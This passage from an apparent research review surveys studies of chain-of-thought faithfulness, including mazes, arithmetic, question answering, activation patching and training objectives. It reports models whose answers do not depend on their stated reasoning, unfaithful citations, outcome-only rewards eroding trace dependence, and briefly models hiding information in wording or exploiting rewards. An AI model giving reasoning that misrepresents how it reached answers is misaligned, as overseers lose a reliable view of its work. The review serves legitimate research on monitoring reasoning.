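| First 50% scrambled | 93.5 | 42.9 | 18.4 | 15.0 |
| Swapped with another problem's | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

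Scrambling 10% of the sentences in the training traces had almost no effect on accuracy, but none of the resulting model's traces passed the checks. This shows that a trace can be useful without being valid. However, the pass rate was bound to be zero because the program can't parse a scrambled block. The rest of each trace was intact, and the block kept all its names and numbers. The first steps of a solution often just copy a value from the problem, such as the 18 ilea, which the model can look up again.

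The results with scrambled traces show that the content of the trace matters. On problems with 15 operations, the model trained with 30% of sentences scrambled got 74.9% of answers right, three times as many as the model with no trace, so the intact part of its traces must have helped. With half the sentences scrambled, the score fell to 42.9%. If a model needed only something that looked roughly like a trace, the amount of scrambling shouldn't make this much difference.

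The results with swapped traces support the same conclusion. Training on these irrelevant traces made the model slightly worse, with an accuracy of 81.7% compared with 87.6% for a model with no traces. The model was probably solving the short problems without using them. It answered nearly every problem of up to four operations correctly, but only 30% of those with 11. On problems with 20 or more operations, it did little better than always answering zero, while the model trained on valid traces got 83.3% right.

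This is likely because a network performs a fixed number of layers of computation for each token it writes. It can work out a short chain of operations within those layers, but for a longer chain it has to write down an intermediate result and continue from there. That result has to be about the right problem.

### Mazes

*Beyond A\** (Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) trained models on records of the steps taken by A\*, a standard algorithm for finding the shortest path, in mazes and a box-pushing puzzle. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) also trained models on A\* records from mazes.

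A\* keeps a list of cells to explore and always takes the one with the lowest $f = g + h$, where $g$ is the number of steps from the start and $h$ is the number of rows plus the number of columns between the cell and the goal. A cell four steps from the start that lies three columns and two rows from the goal has $f = 4 + 5 = 9$. The trace records every cell the algorithm adds to the list or takes off it. A program can replay the trace and reject it if, for example, it enters a wall or takes a cell that was never on the list.

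Valmeekam and colleagues trained models with about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes. They used two kinds of maze for training, one without loops and one with randomly placed walls. The table shows the percentage of test mazes in which the model found a legal path to the goal.

| Training mazes | Training trace | Loop-free | Long corridors | Cave-like | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
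| Loop-free | None | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Loop-free | Valid | 79.9 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Loop-free | Swapped | 83.3 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Random walls | Valid | 40.8 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Random walls | Swapped | 45.8 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

Models trained on the traces of unrelated mazes did about as well as models trained on valid traces, and sometimes much better. Unlike in iGSM, they also did far better than a model trained without traces (83.3% against 10.0%). None of the traces they produced were valid. These results are the strongest evidence so far that a trace can help a model without having anything to do with the problem.

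It's not clear why the results differ between the mazes and the arithmetic. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar mazes only rearrange a grid of the same size, while longer arithmetic problems need more steps in sequence. They also mention experiments in which meaningless filler tokens helped models with tasks the models could compute in parallel. Swapped traces might help in the same way.

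The length of the maze traces may be another reason, since they run to thousands of tokens and give a model many chances to make mistakes. About 31% of the traces from the random-walls model trained on valid traces were malformed, compared with 4% for the model trained on swapped traces. Part of the swapped model's advantage may be that it completes a well-formed trace more often, even though its answer then doesn't depend on that trace.

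Valmeekam and colleagues think consistency matters more than correctness. They trained models on 50,000 loop-free mazes with a mixture of valid and swapped traces, and accuracy was lower than with either kind alone. The models solved 64.7%, 61.8% and 60.0% of loop-free mazes when a quarter, half and three quarters of the traces were swapped, respectively. The lower accuracy with mixtures fits their explanation, but it would also appear if a model learned to rely on valid traces and ignore irrelevant ones, because a model trained on a mixture has no way to determine which to do.

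The maze models trained on valid traces had the same weakness as the arithmetic models. In one experiment, the training traces were 1,000 to 3,500 tokens long. On new mazes that needed traces of that length, 87.9% of the correct paths came with a valid trace. On mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, only 51.8% of the correct paths did, and accuracy fell from 67.8% to 16.2%.

Reinforcement learning that rewards only the answer does not seem to ensure valid traces. Rewarding correct paths raised the random-walls model's accuracy on its own kind of maze from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of correct paths with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The loop-free model's accuracy rose from 79.9% to 89.6%, and about 98% of its correct paths still had valid traces.

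The results were quite different for Qwen3-8B, a larger model that had already learned from ordinary text. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned it on 50,000 loop-free mazes, with the A\* traces written out in sentences. On mazes with long corridors, it solved 99.3% after training with valid traces, 76.6% with swapped traces and 78.2% with no traces. On the three types of loop-free maze, every correct path from the model trained on valid traces came with a valid trace. The model trained on swapped traces did worse than the one trained without traces on four of the five maze types.

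Valmeekam and colleagues present these preliminary results as a sign that their findings carry over to pretrained models. The model trained on swapped traces solved most loop-free mazes without writing a valid trace, but it did no better than the model trained without traces, so the swapped traces do not seem to have helped. Valmeekam and colleagues also note that Qwen3-8B may have been trained on mazes before. Training on valid traces did not produce valid reasoning on every kind of maze. On the cave-like mazes, the model trained without traces solved 61.5%, while the model trained on valid traces solved 53.4%, and only a third of its correct paths had a valid trace.

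### Correct and incorrect traces in question answering

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, ran a similar comparison on questions about written passages. Each trace first names the type of question, then the fact that answers it. In one example, the passage lists a man's jobs, and the question asks where else he worked while he was at Haigazian University from 1965 to 1966. A correct trace identifies the relation as "during" and cites his job at the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. An incorrect trace gives another relation and an irrelevant job, but is still followed by the correct answer, the museum.

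The experiments used three datasets: CoTemp (events that overlap in time), MARCO (real search queries) and bAbI (short artificial stories). The table shows the percentage of correct answers after fine-tuning.

| Dataset and model | Answers only | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| CoTemp, Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| CoTemp, Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
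| MARCO, Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| MARCO, Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| bAbI, Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| bAbI, Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

Training on correct traces beat training on incorrect ones in four of the seven comparisons and lost in three. This is weak evidence that correctness helps, but the evidence that traces help at all is also weak, because training on answers alone beat correct traces in five of the seven. A two-step trace does little more than identify a sentence already in the model's input. If correct traces hardly help, there is little benefit to lose by making them incorrect.

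It is also unclear how incorrect the incorrect traces were. On CoTemp, the two small models trained on wrong facts still cited the right fact 57% and 74% of the time. On MARCO, they cited it more often than the models trained on the right facts (52.5% against 40.6% for Qwen, and 43.9% against 21.4% for Llama). Models that had learned to cite irrelevant facts shouldn't be able to do this. Perhaps the scoring was lenient, or many of the "incorrect" traces contained useful evidence.

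According to the paper's abstract, correct traces led to correct solutions for only 28% of test problems. It's unclear whether that means 28% of all problems or 28% of those with a correct trace, and the results vary too much between datasets for one number to summarise. After a correct trace, the small Llama model answered wrongly up to 51.8% of the time on CoTemp, 94.8% on MARCO and 5.5% on bAbI. The MARCO figure must be a share of the correct traces, since the model got a third of all MARCO answers right.

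Bhambri and colleagues also tested statistically whether correct traces and correct answers are related. They found no significant relation and concluded that the two are independent. But they ran this test on the models trained with incorrect traces, where a relation would be surprising, and failing to detect a relation doesn't prove there is none.

### Which traces people find clear

Bhambri and colleagues then asked 100 people to rate traces on a scale from 1 to 5. Each person saw five examples of one of four kinds: the long, rambling text of DeepSeek-R1 (a large reasoning model), summaries of that text, explanations of it, or the correct two-step traces.

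Fine-tuning on R1's own text gave the most accurate models in all but one case. The two-step traces produced the least accurate models. However, people liked R1's text least. They rated it 3.31 for helping them understand why the model reached its conclusion, compared with 4.86 for the two-step traces, and rated its mental demand at 4.65, compared with 2.31. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should design a model's training text separately from the explanation that users see.

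That advice is sensible if the pattern holds, but the study doesn't show that clarity itself reduces accuracy. R1's traces differ from the two-step traces in length and detail, and they contain a much stronger model's work on the problem. The ratings also measure only how clear a trace seemed, and a reader can find a false explanation clear.

### The argument against calling it reasoning

Based on this work, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that calling trace tokens "reasoning" or "thinking" is wishful and gives people false confidence. Training usually rewards the final answer and ignores the trace. Models can reach correct answers after invalid traces and even learn from irrelevant ones. So when a trace reads like human reasoning, the model may only be imitating the style of its training text.

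Kambhampati and colleagues make a similar argument about length, which people often take as a sign of effort. A model trained on loop-free mazes solved only five of 100 trivial problems with no walls between the start and the goal. On many of these problems, it wrote until it ran out of space. They also describe an experiment in which people saw a model's answers with or without its trace and could not check the answers themselves. Seeing the trace, or a summary of it, made people more likely to accept wrong answers. They therefore want people to base their trust on independent checks of the answer.

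They accept that some passages in a trace may be interpretable, but say that this can be accidental and that users can't rely on it. They don't object to research on how the tokens help the model.

As an alternative, they suggest that a trace is a learned addition to the prompt. For a task $T$, there may be some extra text $PA$ for which

$$P(\text{correct answer} \mid T + PA) > P(\text{correct answer} \mid T),$$

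and nothing in this formula requires the extra text to make sense to people. That's true, but nothing in it rules out a valid derivation either. Writing "each marsh has 21 manatees" is an excellent addition to the prompt if the next step is to multiply by the number of manatees. The formula describes what a useful trace does and leaves open why it works, and in long iGSM problems the content is clearly a large part of the reason.

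The most obvious objection to all these experiments is that the models are small. Puduppully and colleagues agree that nobody should extrapolate directly from their models to the most capable systems. The two experiments with 8-billion-parameter models suggest that size or prior training may matter. Training on valid traces beat training on altered ones on all five maze types for Qwen3-8B and by 2.7 points on CoTemp for Llama-3.1-8B. These results go in the opposite direction from the most striking small-model results, though two experiments are limited evidence.

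In the main iGSM experiment, small models trained on synthetic tasks produced worse derivations on longer problems. This happened even though every training trace was valid, the format was fixed, and nothing in the setup rewarded hiding anything. Traces built from program execution have some of the same advantages, so this result is a reason to test models trained on them with programs longer than those in training.

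### When a trace should reduce the data needed

*CoT Information* (Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty, 2025) presents a theory that helps explain when training on traces should be useful. It treats learning as choosing from a set $H$ of candidate rules, which includes the true rule $h_\star$. Each rule turns a problem into a trace and an answer, and the learner keeps any rule that matches all the examples it sees.

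The rules to worry about are those that give the wrong answer on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of problems. The CoT information measures how easily examples expose the most elusive of these bad rules:

$$I(\varepsilon) = \min_{\text{bad } h}\; -\ln P\big(h \text{ and } h_\star \text{ give the same trace and answer}\big).$$

The chance that a given bad rule matches one example is at most $e^{-I(\varepsilon)}$, so the chance that it matches $m$ examples is at most $e^{-mI(\varepsilon)}$. Adding up these chances over all the rules shows that

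$$m = \frac{\ln |H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{I(\varepsilon)}$$

examples are enough to remove every bad rule, except with probability $\delta$.

Suppose, for illustration, that there are a million candidate rules, $\delta$ is 5%, and the most accurate bad rule gives a wrong answer on 1% of problems. If the learner sees only answers, $I$ is $-\ln 0.99 \approx 0.01$, and it needs about 1,700 examples. Now suppose the learner also sees traces, and each bad rule's trace and answer both match the true ones on at most half of the problems. Then $I$ is at least $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, and 25 examples are enough.

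Traces reduce the number of training examples needed when rules that give nearly the same answers reach them by visibly different steps. A trace unrelated to how the rule computes its answer doesn't reduce the number. If each trace reveals the complete rule, one example is enough.

Altabaa and colleagues tested the theory on two kinds of small simulated machine. The first reads a string of ten symbols, moving from state to state, and then accepts or rejects the string. In theory, showing the learner the sequence of states should cut the number of examples needed by a factor of about 600. In simulations, the factor was between 100 and 1,000. The second kind repeatedly computes the next digit from the previous eight. Its predicted factor was 6, and the simulated factor was about 5.

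Logs of program runs resemble these sequences of states, so there is good reason to expect them to help a model learn to follow programs. The case for measured features, such as those in BrainCoT's traces, is less clear. They should reduce the amount of data the model needs if it works out its answer from the measurements, because learning to measure is then part of learning to answer. If the model can learn the measurements and the answer separately, the theory predicts no reduction, however accurate the measurements are.

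Under the theory, traces can also do harm. If none of the candidate rules can reproduce the training traces, a learner that tries to match both traces and answers may learn nothing, even if it could have learned from the answers alone. Swapped traces are an extreme example, since a problem doesn't determine the trace of another problem. Real training is less vulnerable to this problem because it also scores the answer tokens separately. In iGSM, models trained on swapped traces did slightly worse than models trained without traces.

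The maze models trained from scratch are the exception, because swapped traces helped them greatly. The theory describes how many examples an ideal learner needs. It doesn't cover whether a real network will learn the right rule in training, or what the network gains from computing over extra tokens, and one of these probably explains the benefit of the swapped traces. The theory's guarantee also applies only to the answer, so a model could need far less data because it trained on traces and still write invalid traces on new problems.

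## Whether answers depend on the stated evidence

A trace can be true and valid even if the model gets its answer some other way. To test for this, researchers change the trace, or the evidence it cites, and see whether the answer changes. Most of these tests derive from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* by Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023).

### What each test can show

An answer about the invented heart-rate trace mentioned earlier could read, "There are 20 beats in ten seconds, which is 120 a minute. That is above 100, so the rate is fast."

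| Test | What the researcher does | If the answer changes | If the answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the trace short | Stops after "ten seconds" and asks for the answer | The missing part helped, or answering halfway through confused the model | The model could already tell, though it may normally use the rest as well |
| Insert an error | Changes 20 to 11 and lets the model continue | The model used the number, or it adopted a number it hadn't needed before | The model ignored the number, or noticed the error and corrected it |
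| Use filler | Replaces the trace with dots | The words mattered, or the dots confused the model | The model didn't need the words |
| Delete the cited passage | Removes the cited heartbeats from the recording | The model used them, or the gap confused it | The model didn't use them, or the rest of the recording shows the same rate |

Lanham and colleagues introduced the first three tests for reasoning traces. They also reworded traces to check whether a model was hiding information in its choice of words. Deleting the cited evidence is an older idea, which DeYoung and colleagues used in their ERASER benchmark in 2020.

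The tests used a model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. On a set of logic questions, writing a trace raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet only the algebra answers depended more on the trace.

Replacing the trace with dots did not improve accuracy, and rewording it made little difference, so the benefit of a trace seemed to come from its content. In the maze experiments, by contrast, small models learned to benefit from unrelated traces, but Lanham and colleagues' model had not been trained with filler.

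On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after writing a trace more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did, probably because the larger model could solve more of the questions without writing anything down. If so, a model's answers may depend less on its traces as it gets better at a task, even if the traces don't get worse.

### Why a changed answer can mislead

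In one example from Lanham and colleagues, a model had to work out what share of a population owns at least four televisions, given that 30% own at least one and 24% of those own at least four. The answer is 24% of 30%, or 7.2%. The researchers changed 24% to 20% in the model's reasoning trace but left the question unchanged. The model continued from the altered number, got 6%, and chose the closest option, 4.67%.

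So the trace can determine the answer, even when it contradicts the question. But this doesn't prove that the model relied on its original trace. It might have worked out 7.2% directly from the question and changed its answer only because the edited trace contradicted it.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, tried to separate these possibilities by changing the model's internal state instead of its text. Each problem consists of facts about made-up names and a question that takes two to six lookups to answer. The model writes down the name it finds at each step. In the text test, they replaced one of the names the model had written and let it continue.

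The other test uses activation patching. Activations are the numbers a network computes internally at each token. The researchers ran the model on a version of the problem in which one step leads to a different name, and saved the activations where the model wrote that name. They then copied those activations into the same place in the original run. The written name stayed the same, but the network's internal state there now represented the other name. The researchers counted a step as used if the final answer changed to the one the other name leads to.

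Editing the text changed 88.2% of Qwen3-4B's answers in this way, while patching changed 76.9%. Patching at random places changed 11.3%. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates dependence, especially on the easiest problems, where the gap was 20 points.

That may be right, but patching probably understates dependence. Patching the original fact in the question, which the model had to use, changed only 83% of answers. The patch also left the old name in the text, where it was still available to the network's earlier layers. Some of the gap probably comes from these weaknesses. By either measure, most of the steps Qwen3-4B wrote affected its answers. A smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, did much worse on long problems. Patching changed 68.4% of its answers on problems with two lookups but only 29.7% on those with six.

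### Why an unchanged answer can mislead

In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on tasks where a fixed rule turns the trace into an answer, so every edit to the trace implies a particular new answer. Their edits are therefore more informative than the scrambling Gui and colleagues tried on BrainCoT, which lowered accuracy but didn't imply a specific new answer.

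In one task, a model traces a short Python function from CRUXEval and predicts its output. The researchers then either insert a wrong value into a correct trace or correct a wrong trace, and ask for the output again. The largest model, Qwen3-235B, gave an output that matched its own trace in 74% of cases. Its output matched the trace both before and after the edit in only 16% of cases.

The same model did far better at grading chemistry answers, where it fills in a list of true-or-false criteria and adds up their weights; the figures were 83% and 70%. The difference makes sense because a model can rerun a short program without writing out the steps, but has trouble predicting a grade without adding up the list.

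The CRUXEval result is partly encouraging, because the test counts a model as failing to depend on the trace when it ignores a false value, goes back to the program and gets the right output. However, models followed edits that introduced errors more often than edits that corrected them, so someone who fixes a mistake in a model's trace can't count on the answer changing to match.

The tests also don't all measure the same thing. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) describes training models to score better on individual tests. In one set of six comparisons, training on the test that cuts traces short improved the score on that test every time, but the average score on the test that inserts mistakes fell slightly.

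### Real quotations that make no difference

A model can quote its source accurately without basing its answer on the quotation. *SAE-Audit* (Shen, 2026) measured both whether quotations were accurate and whether the models used them, testing deepseek-v4-flash and GPT-5.6-terra. Each model read the plans for 250 clinical trials, predicted whether each trial would finish or stop early, and supported the prediction with up to five exact quotations. Each model also estimated the number of participants for another 250 plans.

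Between 16% and 19% of the quotations could not be found in the plans, even allowing for small differences in wording. To test whether the models used the evidence they cited, Shen deleted the cited passages and compared the effect with deleting random passages of the same number and length. When the models predicted whether a trial would finish, deleting the cited passages changed deepseek-v4-flash's probability 1.4 times as much as deleting random ones, and GPT-5.6-terra's 1.2 times as much. In 37% of the plans, deepseek-v4-flash gave exactly the same probability after the passages it had cited were deleted.

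These quotations may still have been relevant. The rest of the plan may have supported the same conclusion, and a model that gives round numbers such as 70% may not reflect a small change in its answer.

Shen's study also applies this test to a completely accurate explanation. A simple statistical predictor detects concepts in the plan, such as a requirement for laboratory confirmation of cancer, and adds a fixed weight for each one. Its explanation lists the five largest weights and quotes the passage where each concept is clearest, so these concepts certainly affected the prediction. Deleting the quoted passages changed the predicted probability 2.6 times as much as deleting random ones.

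However, the change was in the expected direction for only 79% of plans, partly because the same concept can appear in several passages. The language models reached 68–74% across the two tasks, a smaller shortfall when measured against 79% than against 100%. The predictor had no advantage in estimating the number of participants, where all three ratios were between 1.8 and 1.9.

In another experiment, Shen gave the models a list of the concepts in each plan and told them whether trials with each concept had tended to finish, but reversed every label. The false list lowered deepseek-v4-flash's accuracy by 8.1 points. GPT-5.6-terra changed its answers less often and scored 63.7% with the list, compared with 62.9% without it. So deepseek-v4-flash readily followed false evidence in its prompt, although removing the evidence it had chosen itself often didn't change its answer.

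### Correct claims next to the wrong explanation

In *Decodable but Not Faithful*, Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) tried to tie explanations to facts during training. Each training text contains a problem, an explanation and a short claim that a program can verify, such as how a piece of code's running time grows with the size of its input. They trained the network to encode the verified fact in its internal states during the explanation.

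Suppose the explanation covers a set of tokens $S$, and the network computes a list of numbers $h_i$, called a hidden state, at each token $i$. The method averages these hidden states:

$$z = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} h_i.$$

A simple classifier then tries to predict the program's verdict from $z$. The consistency loss, $L_{cons}$, is high when the classifier gets it wrong. Training minimises

$$L = L_{LM} + \lambda_{claim} L_{claim} + \lambda_{cons} L_{cons},$$

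where $L_{LM}$ is the usual loss for predicting the next token, $L_{claim}$ is the loss on the claim, and the two $\lambda$ values set the weights. If the classifier succeeds, the fact is "decodable" from the hidden states. Ananthula and Kumarappan wanted to know whether the explanation would then also match the fact.

On code, the models made 12 claims about each program, including its running time and whether it modified its input. With the consistency loss, the classifier recovered 98.6% of these claims from the hidden states, compared with 28.6% without it. The researchers call this percentage coupling. However, none of the 20 explanations they read correctly described what the program did.

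One program was selection sort, which repeatedly finds the smallest remaining item in a list and moves it into place. The model correctly claimed that the running time grows with the square of the list's length, but its explanation was that the program "Computes the sum of a list with a single pass", with a running time that grows only in proportion to the length. Overall, the explanations gave the right running time in about 18% of cases, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among the three options.

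This is possible because a hidden state can contain information that the word at that position does not express. The network computes each state from all the text so far, including the program.

Correct claims did not require coupling either. In a second run with GPT-2, an older, small language model, about 98% of claims were correct with or without the consistency loss, but coupling was 100% with the loss and 18.5% without it. Measuring only whether claims were correct would not have revealed this difference.

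Ananthula and Kumarappan also raised the weight on the consistency loss from 1 to 10,000, but the explanations did not improve. The classifier was nearly perfect after one pass through the data, so there was almost no loss left to multiply. More fundamentally, the consistency loss is not computed from the words of the explanation. It can change model weights that help produce those words, but it does not favour "sorts a list" over "computes a sum".

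In the training data, each program was deliberately paired with an explanation of a different one, so the next-token loss trained the model to write wrong explanations. The experiment therefore can't show how often a model trained on true explanations would make this kind of error, a limitation acknowledged in the paper. It does show that making a fact decodable doesn't undo the effect of training on false text, and that a high score from such a classifier is no evidence that the explanation is true.

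The other experiments show similar gaps between what a classifier can decode and what a model does:

- **Proofs.** The model had to state whether a short mathematical proof was valid. When the classifier used only the explanation, it was right every time, but the model's own verdict was right only 64% of the time. When the researchers paired a valid proof with an explanation of why a proof fails, the classifier followed the explanation.
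- **Go.** The classifier sorted positions in the board game Go into ten bands by the chance of winning. It was right 81.1% of the time with the consistency loss and 25.1% without. But the commentary it read came from templates that used the computed chance of winning, so the text already contained a strong clue.
- **Fact-checking.** A classifier that read only the evidence was right about 44% of the time. When it could also read the statement under test, it was right about 84% of the time, probably because the statement's wording often gave the answer away.

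The best evidence that the consistency loss can make claims depend more on the stated explanation comes from activation patching in a tiny two-layer network, trained on artificial examples with eight possible facts. The researchers copied the hidden states of one explanation into a run with a different explanation and checked which explanation the claim matched. When they copied the states after the first layer, the claim matched the copied explanation in 73–89% of cases for models trained with the consistency loss, compared with 31% for a model trained without it. Copying after the final layer had no effect in any model, because no later layer remained to pass the information to the claim.

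All these models could state the right claim every time, so an accuracy test would have missed the difference in dependence. But the test used only 64 pairs of examples per model, and the paper reports no comparable patching test of the claims about code. The test also concerns hidden states, and the selection-sort example shows that these can contain something quite different from the words.

Ananthula and Kumarappan conclude that the consistency loss is useful for measuring and shaping what hidden states contain but can't guarantee faithful explanations. They suggest rewarding a model when the text it writes agrees with the verifier, then using interventions to check that the model isn't just exploiting the reward.

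### What ordinary fine-tuning does

Fine-tuning a model on questions and answers alone gives it practice at answering without writing out its reasoning. Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested whether this makes the model's later answers depend less on the reasoning it writes. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on medical exams, everyday reasoning and school mathematics. Only the mathematics data included worked steps.

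After training on medical or everyday questions, Llama more often kept the same answer when the researchers cut its reasoning traces short or replaced steps with dots. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed little. The published examples suggest that Llama's answers depended less on its traces because the traces added nothing to the question. In one example, the fine-tuned model had to diagnose an eye problem, and step after step repeated that the patient had pain or blurry vision and needed immediate attention.

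Later studies found that the kind of training affects how much a model's answer depends on its reasoning trace. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) examined versions of Mistral-7B at different stages of training. It found that supervised fine-tuning made the answer depend less on the trace and more on the instruction. Training on human preferences also made the answer depend less on the trace.

*RFEval* (2026) compared differently trained versions of two 7-billion-parameter models and found that reinforcement learning can reduce faithfulness. Its explanation is that reinforcement learning, unlike supervised fine-tuning on traces, doesn't directly reward a trace that is coherent with the answer. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) found that faithfulness also tended to fall during reinforcement learning in models that take images as well as text.

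### Rewarding only the answer, and how to repair the damage

The most detailed study of this problem is *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* by Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026). They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically graded problems such as rotating a grid of numbers or solving a small sudoku. They based the reward only on the model's final answer.

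Their first measure, Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), is a finer version of cutting the trace short. Let $p_k$ be the probability that the model gives to its final answer after only the first $k$ tokens of a trace, and $p_T$ the probability after all $T$ tokens. Then

$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} JS(p_k, p_T),$$

where $JS$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Here the two distributions are simply the chances of giving or not giving that answer. If the probability is 0.95 from the start, CIR is zero. If it is 0.20 for the first half of the trace and 0.95 for the second, the divergence in the first half is about 0.33 (using natural logarithms), and CIR is about 0.17.

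CIR can be low even when the answer depends on a short part of the trace. If the same jump from 0.20 to 0.95 comes a tenth of the way through the trace, because the model finds the answer early and spends the rest checking it, CIR is only about 0.03.

Their other measure, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), tests whether the trace contains enough information for someone else to reach an answer. The researchers removed any explicit statement of the answer, then gave the trace to GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without. SR is 1 if GPT-4o-mini gave the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. SR doesn't test whether the reasoning is correct, so a trace that miscounts 20 heartbeats as 22 and calculates a rate of 132 a minute can score as well as a correct one.

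During training, CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR fell on 17. By the end, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Both measures reliably improved only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points.

To check whether the traces were unnecessary, Yu and colleagues trained other models to answer directly. On tasks where both CIR and SR had ended below 0.15, the models that wrote traces were about five points less accurate on average than the ones that didn't. Where either measure ended high, the models that wrote traces were about 18 points more accurate. This control makes the low CIR scores much more convincing, because it shows that the model could learn those tasks just as well without a trace.

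A little supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning repaired much of the problem. Yu and colleagues picked eight tasks on which both measures had been close to zero. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote traces for them, explaining each step as if to a student, and the researchers trained Qwen on the traces but not on the final answers. These are the approximate scores after the reinforcement learning that followed:

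| Traces used for fine-tuning | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at around 30% without the traces and generally reached 50–63% with larger numbers of them. The model's own reasoning also became more concrete. On a task that involves a series of changes to a grid of numbers, the model mostly restated the instructions after reinforcement learning alone, but with 64 traces beforehand it wrote out the grid after each change.

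Adding either CIR or SR to the reward also raised both measures without lowering accuracy. Other methods, such as *LIFT* (2025), more directly train models to base their answers on the stated evidence.

The repair with o3-mini's traces is encouraging for checkable reasoning because a program could easily log every step of a task such as rotating a grid. It also suggests that supervised fine-tuning can have the opposite effect from the one Lobo and colleagues found if the training text contains useful steps. But this experiment, like those with BrainCoT and program execution, did not test equally detailed false traces for comparison.

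## Training objectives that reward dependence on the reasoning

A model can write true statements and then ignore them, so several research groups have tried to train models to use what they write. Rewarding only correct answers does not encourage this, because a model can earn the reward through statistical shortcuts that skip its intermediate steps (*Counterfactual Sensitivity for Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, 2025).

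In *Making Reasoning Matter*, Paul, West and colleagues (2024) found that twelve language models did not reliably use their intermediate steps. They then built FRODO, an early method that trains small models to write correct steps and to reason from them. Most later methods have concentrated on getting models to use their steps, without directly training them to write correct ones.

### The negative result of 2024

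Ley, Tanneru and colleagues (2024), in *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had little success. They measured dependence by cutting traces short at successive points and plotting the probability of the eventual answer at each one. The score is the area above that curve. A probability of 0.9 throughout gives a score of 0.1, and a probability of 0.2 for the first half of the trace and 0.9 for the second gives 0.45.

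They used high-scoring traces as prompt examples or fine-tuning data. They also tried shifting the model's activations in a direction associated with high scores, but this brought no significant improvement.

Fine-tuning on selected traces raised GPT-3.5's score on logic questions from 0.40 to 0.51 but left its algebra score at about 0.64. Llama-3-8B's logic score rose from 0.41 to 0.44, which could be chance. Training Llama on answers alone raised the same score to 0.65. Answer-only training seems unlikely to have taught the model to rely on its reasoning, but it may have made the model less confident when a trace broke off halfway.

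The effect on accuracy is hard to judge because each accuracy figure had a margin of error of about five points. The clearest disadvantage was on a set of questions about common misconceptions, where Llama's score rose from 0.23 to 0.31 but its accuracy stayed at about 55%. Training on answers alone raised accuracy to 75%.

The results are probably weak because fine-tuning only teaches a model to reproduce the words of a reasoning trace, and those words don't show whether the model used them. The later methods change the trace, the question or the training update so that what the model learns depends on whether it uses the trace.

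### Replacing steps and training on what follows

*LIFT*, first released in 2025 as FRIT, scores each step of a trace by replacing it. A program picks an irrelevant fact on a related topic from a collection of about 350,000 facts and sums. The model rewords this fact to match the style of the trace and continues from there. If $a$ is the original answer, $q$ the question, $r$ the original trace and $r^{(i)}$ the trace after replacing step $i$, the score is

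$$s_i = \ln P(a \mid q, r) - \ln P(a \mid q, r^{(i)}).$$

If the replacement cuts the probability of the original answer from 0.9 to 0.3, the score is $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$.

The model then trains on the altered traces. In an invented example, the original trace says that three bags of four apples make 12 apples, and that eating two leaves 10. The program replaces the first step with "7 and 9 make 16", and the model continues with "16 minus 2 is 14". Training skips the replaced step, so the model learns to write "16 minus 2 is 14" after an irrelevant fact, but not to write irrelevant facts itself. A higher score gives this continuation more weight, and when the score is high enough, the training text also ends with the correct answer, 10.

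The two parts of that text conflict, because the continuation teaches the model to carry on from whatever it has written, while the added answer teaches it to be right regardless. In an experiment with Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, increasing the weight on the answer raised accuracy but lowered the average score. With no weight on the answer, the average score was 3.14 and accuracy was 39%. At half the usual weight they were 1.81 and 82%, and at the usual weight 1.33 and 87%.

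The table compares *LIFT* at the usual weight with the same models fine-tuned on final answers. Accuracy is in percent. (StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions that require combining several facts.)

| Model and test | Score, answers only | Score, LIFT | Accuracy, answers only | Accuracy, LIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 1.16 | 1.71 | 50 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 0.58 | 1.33 | 90 | 87 |
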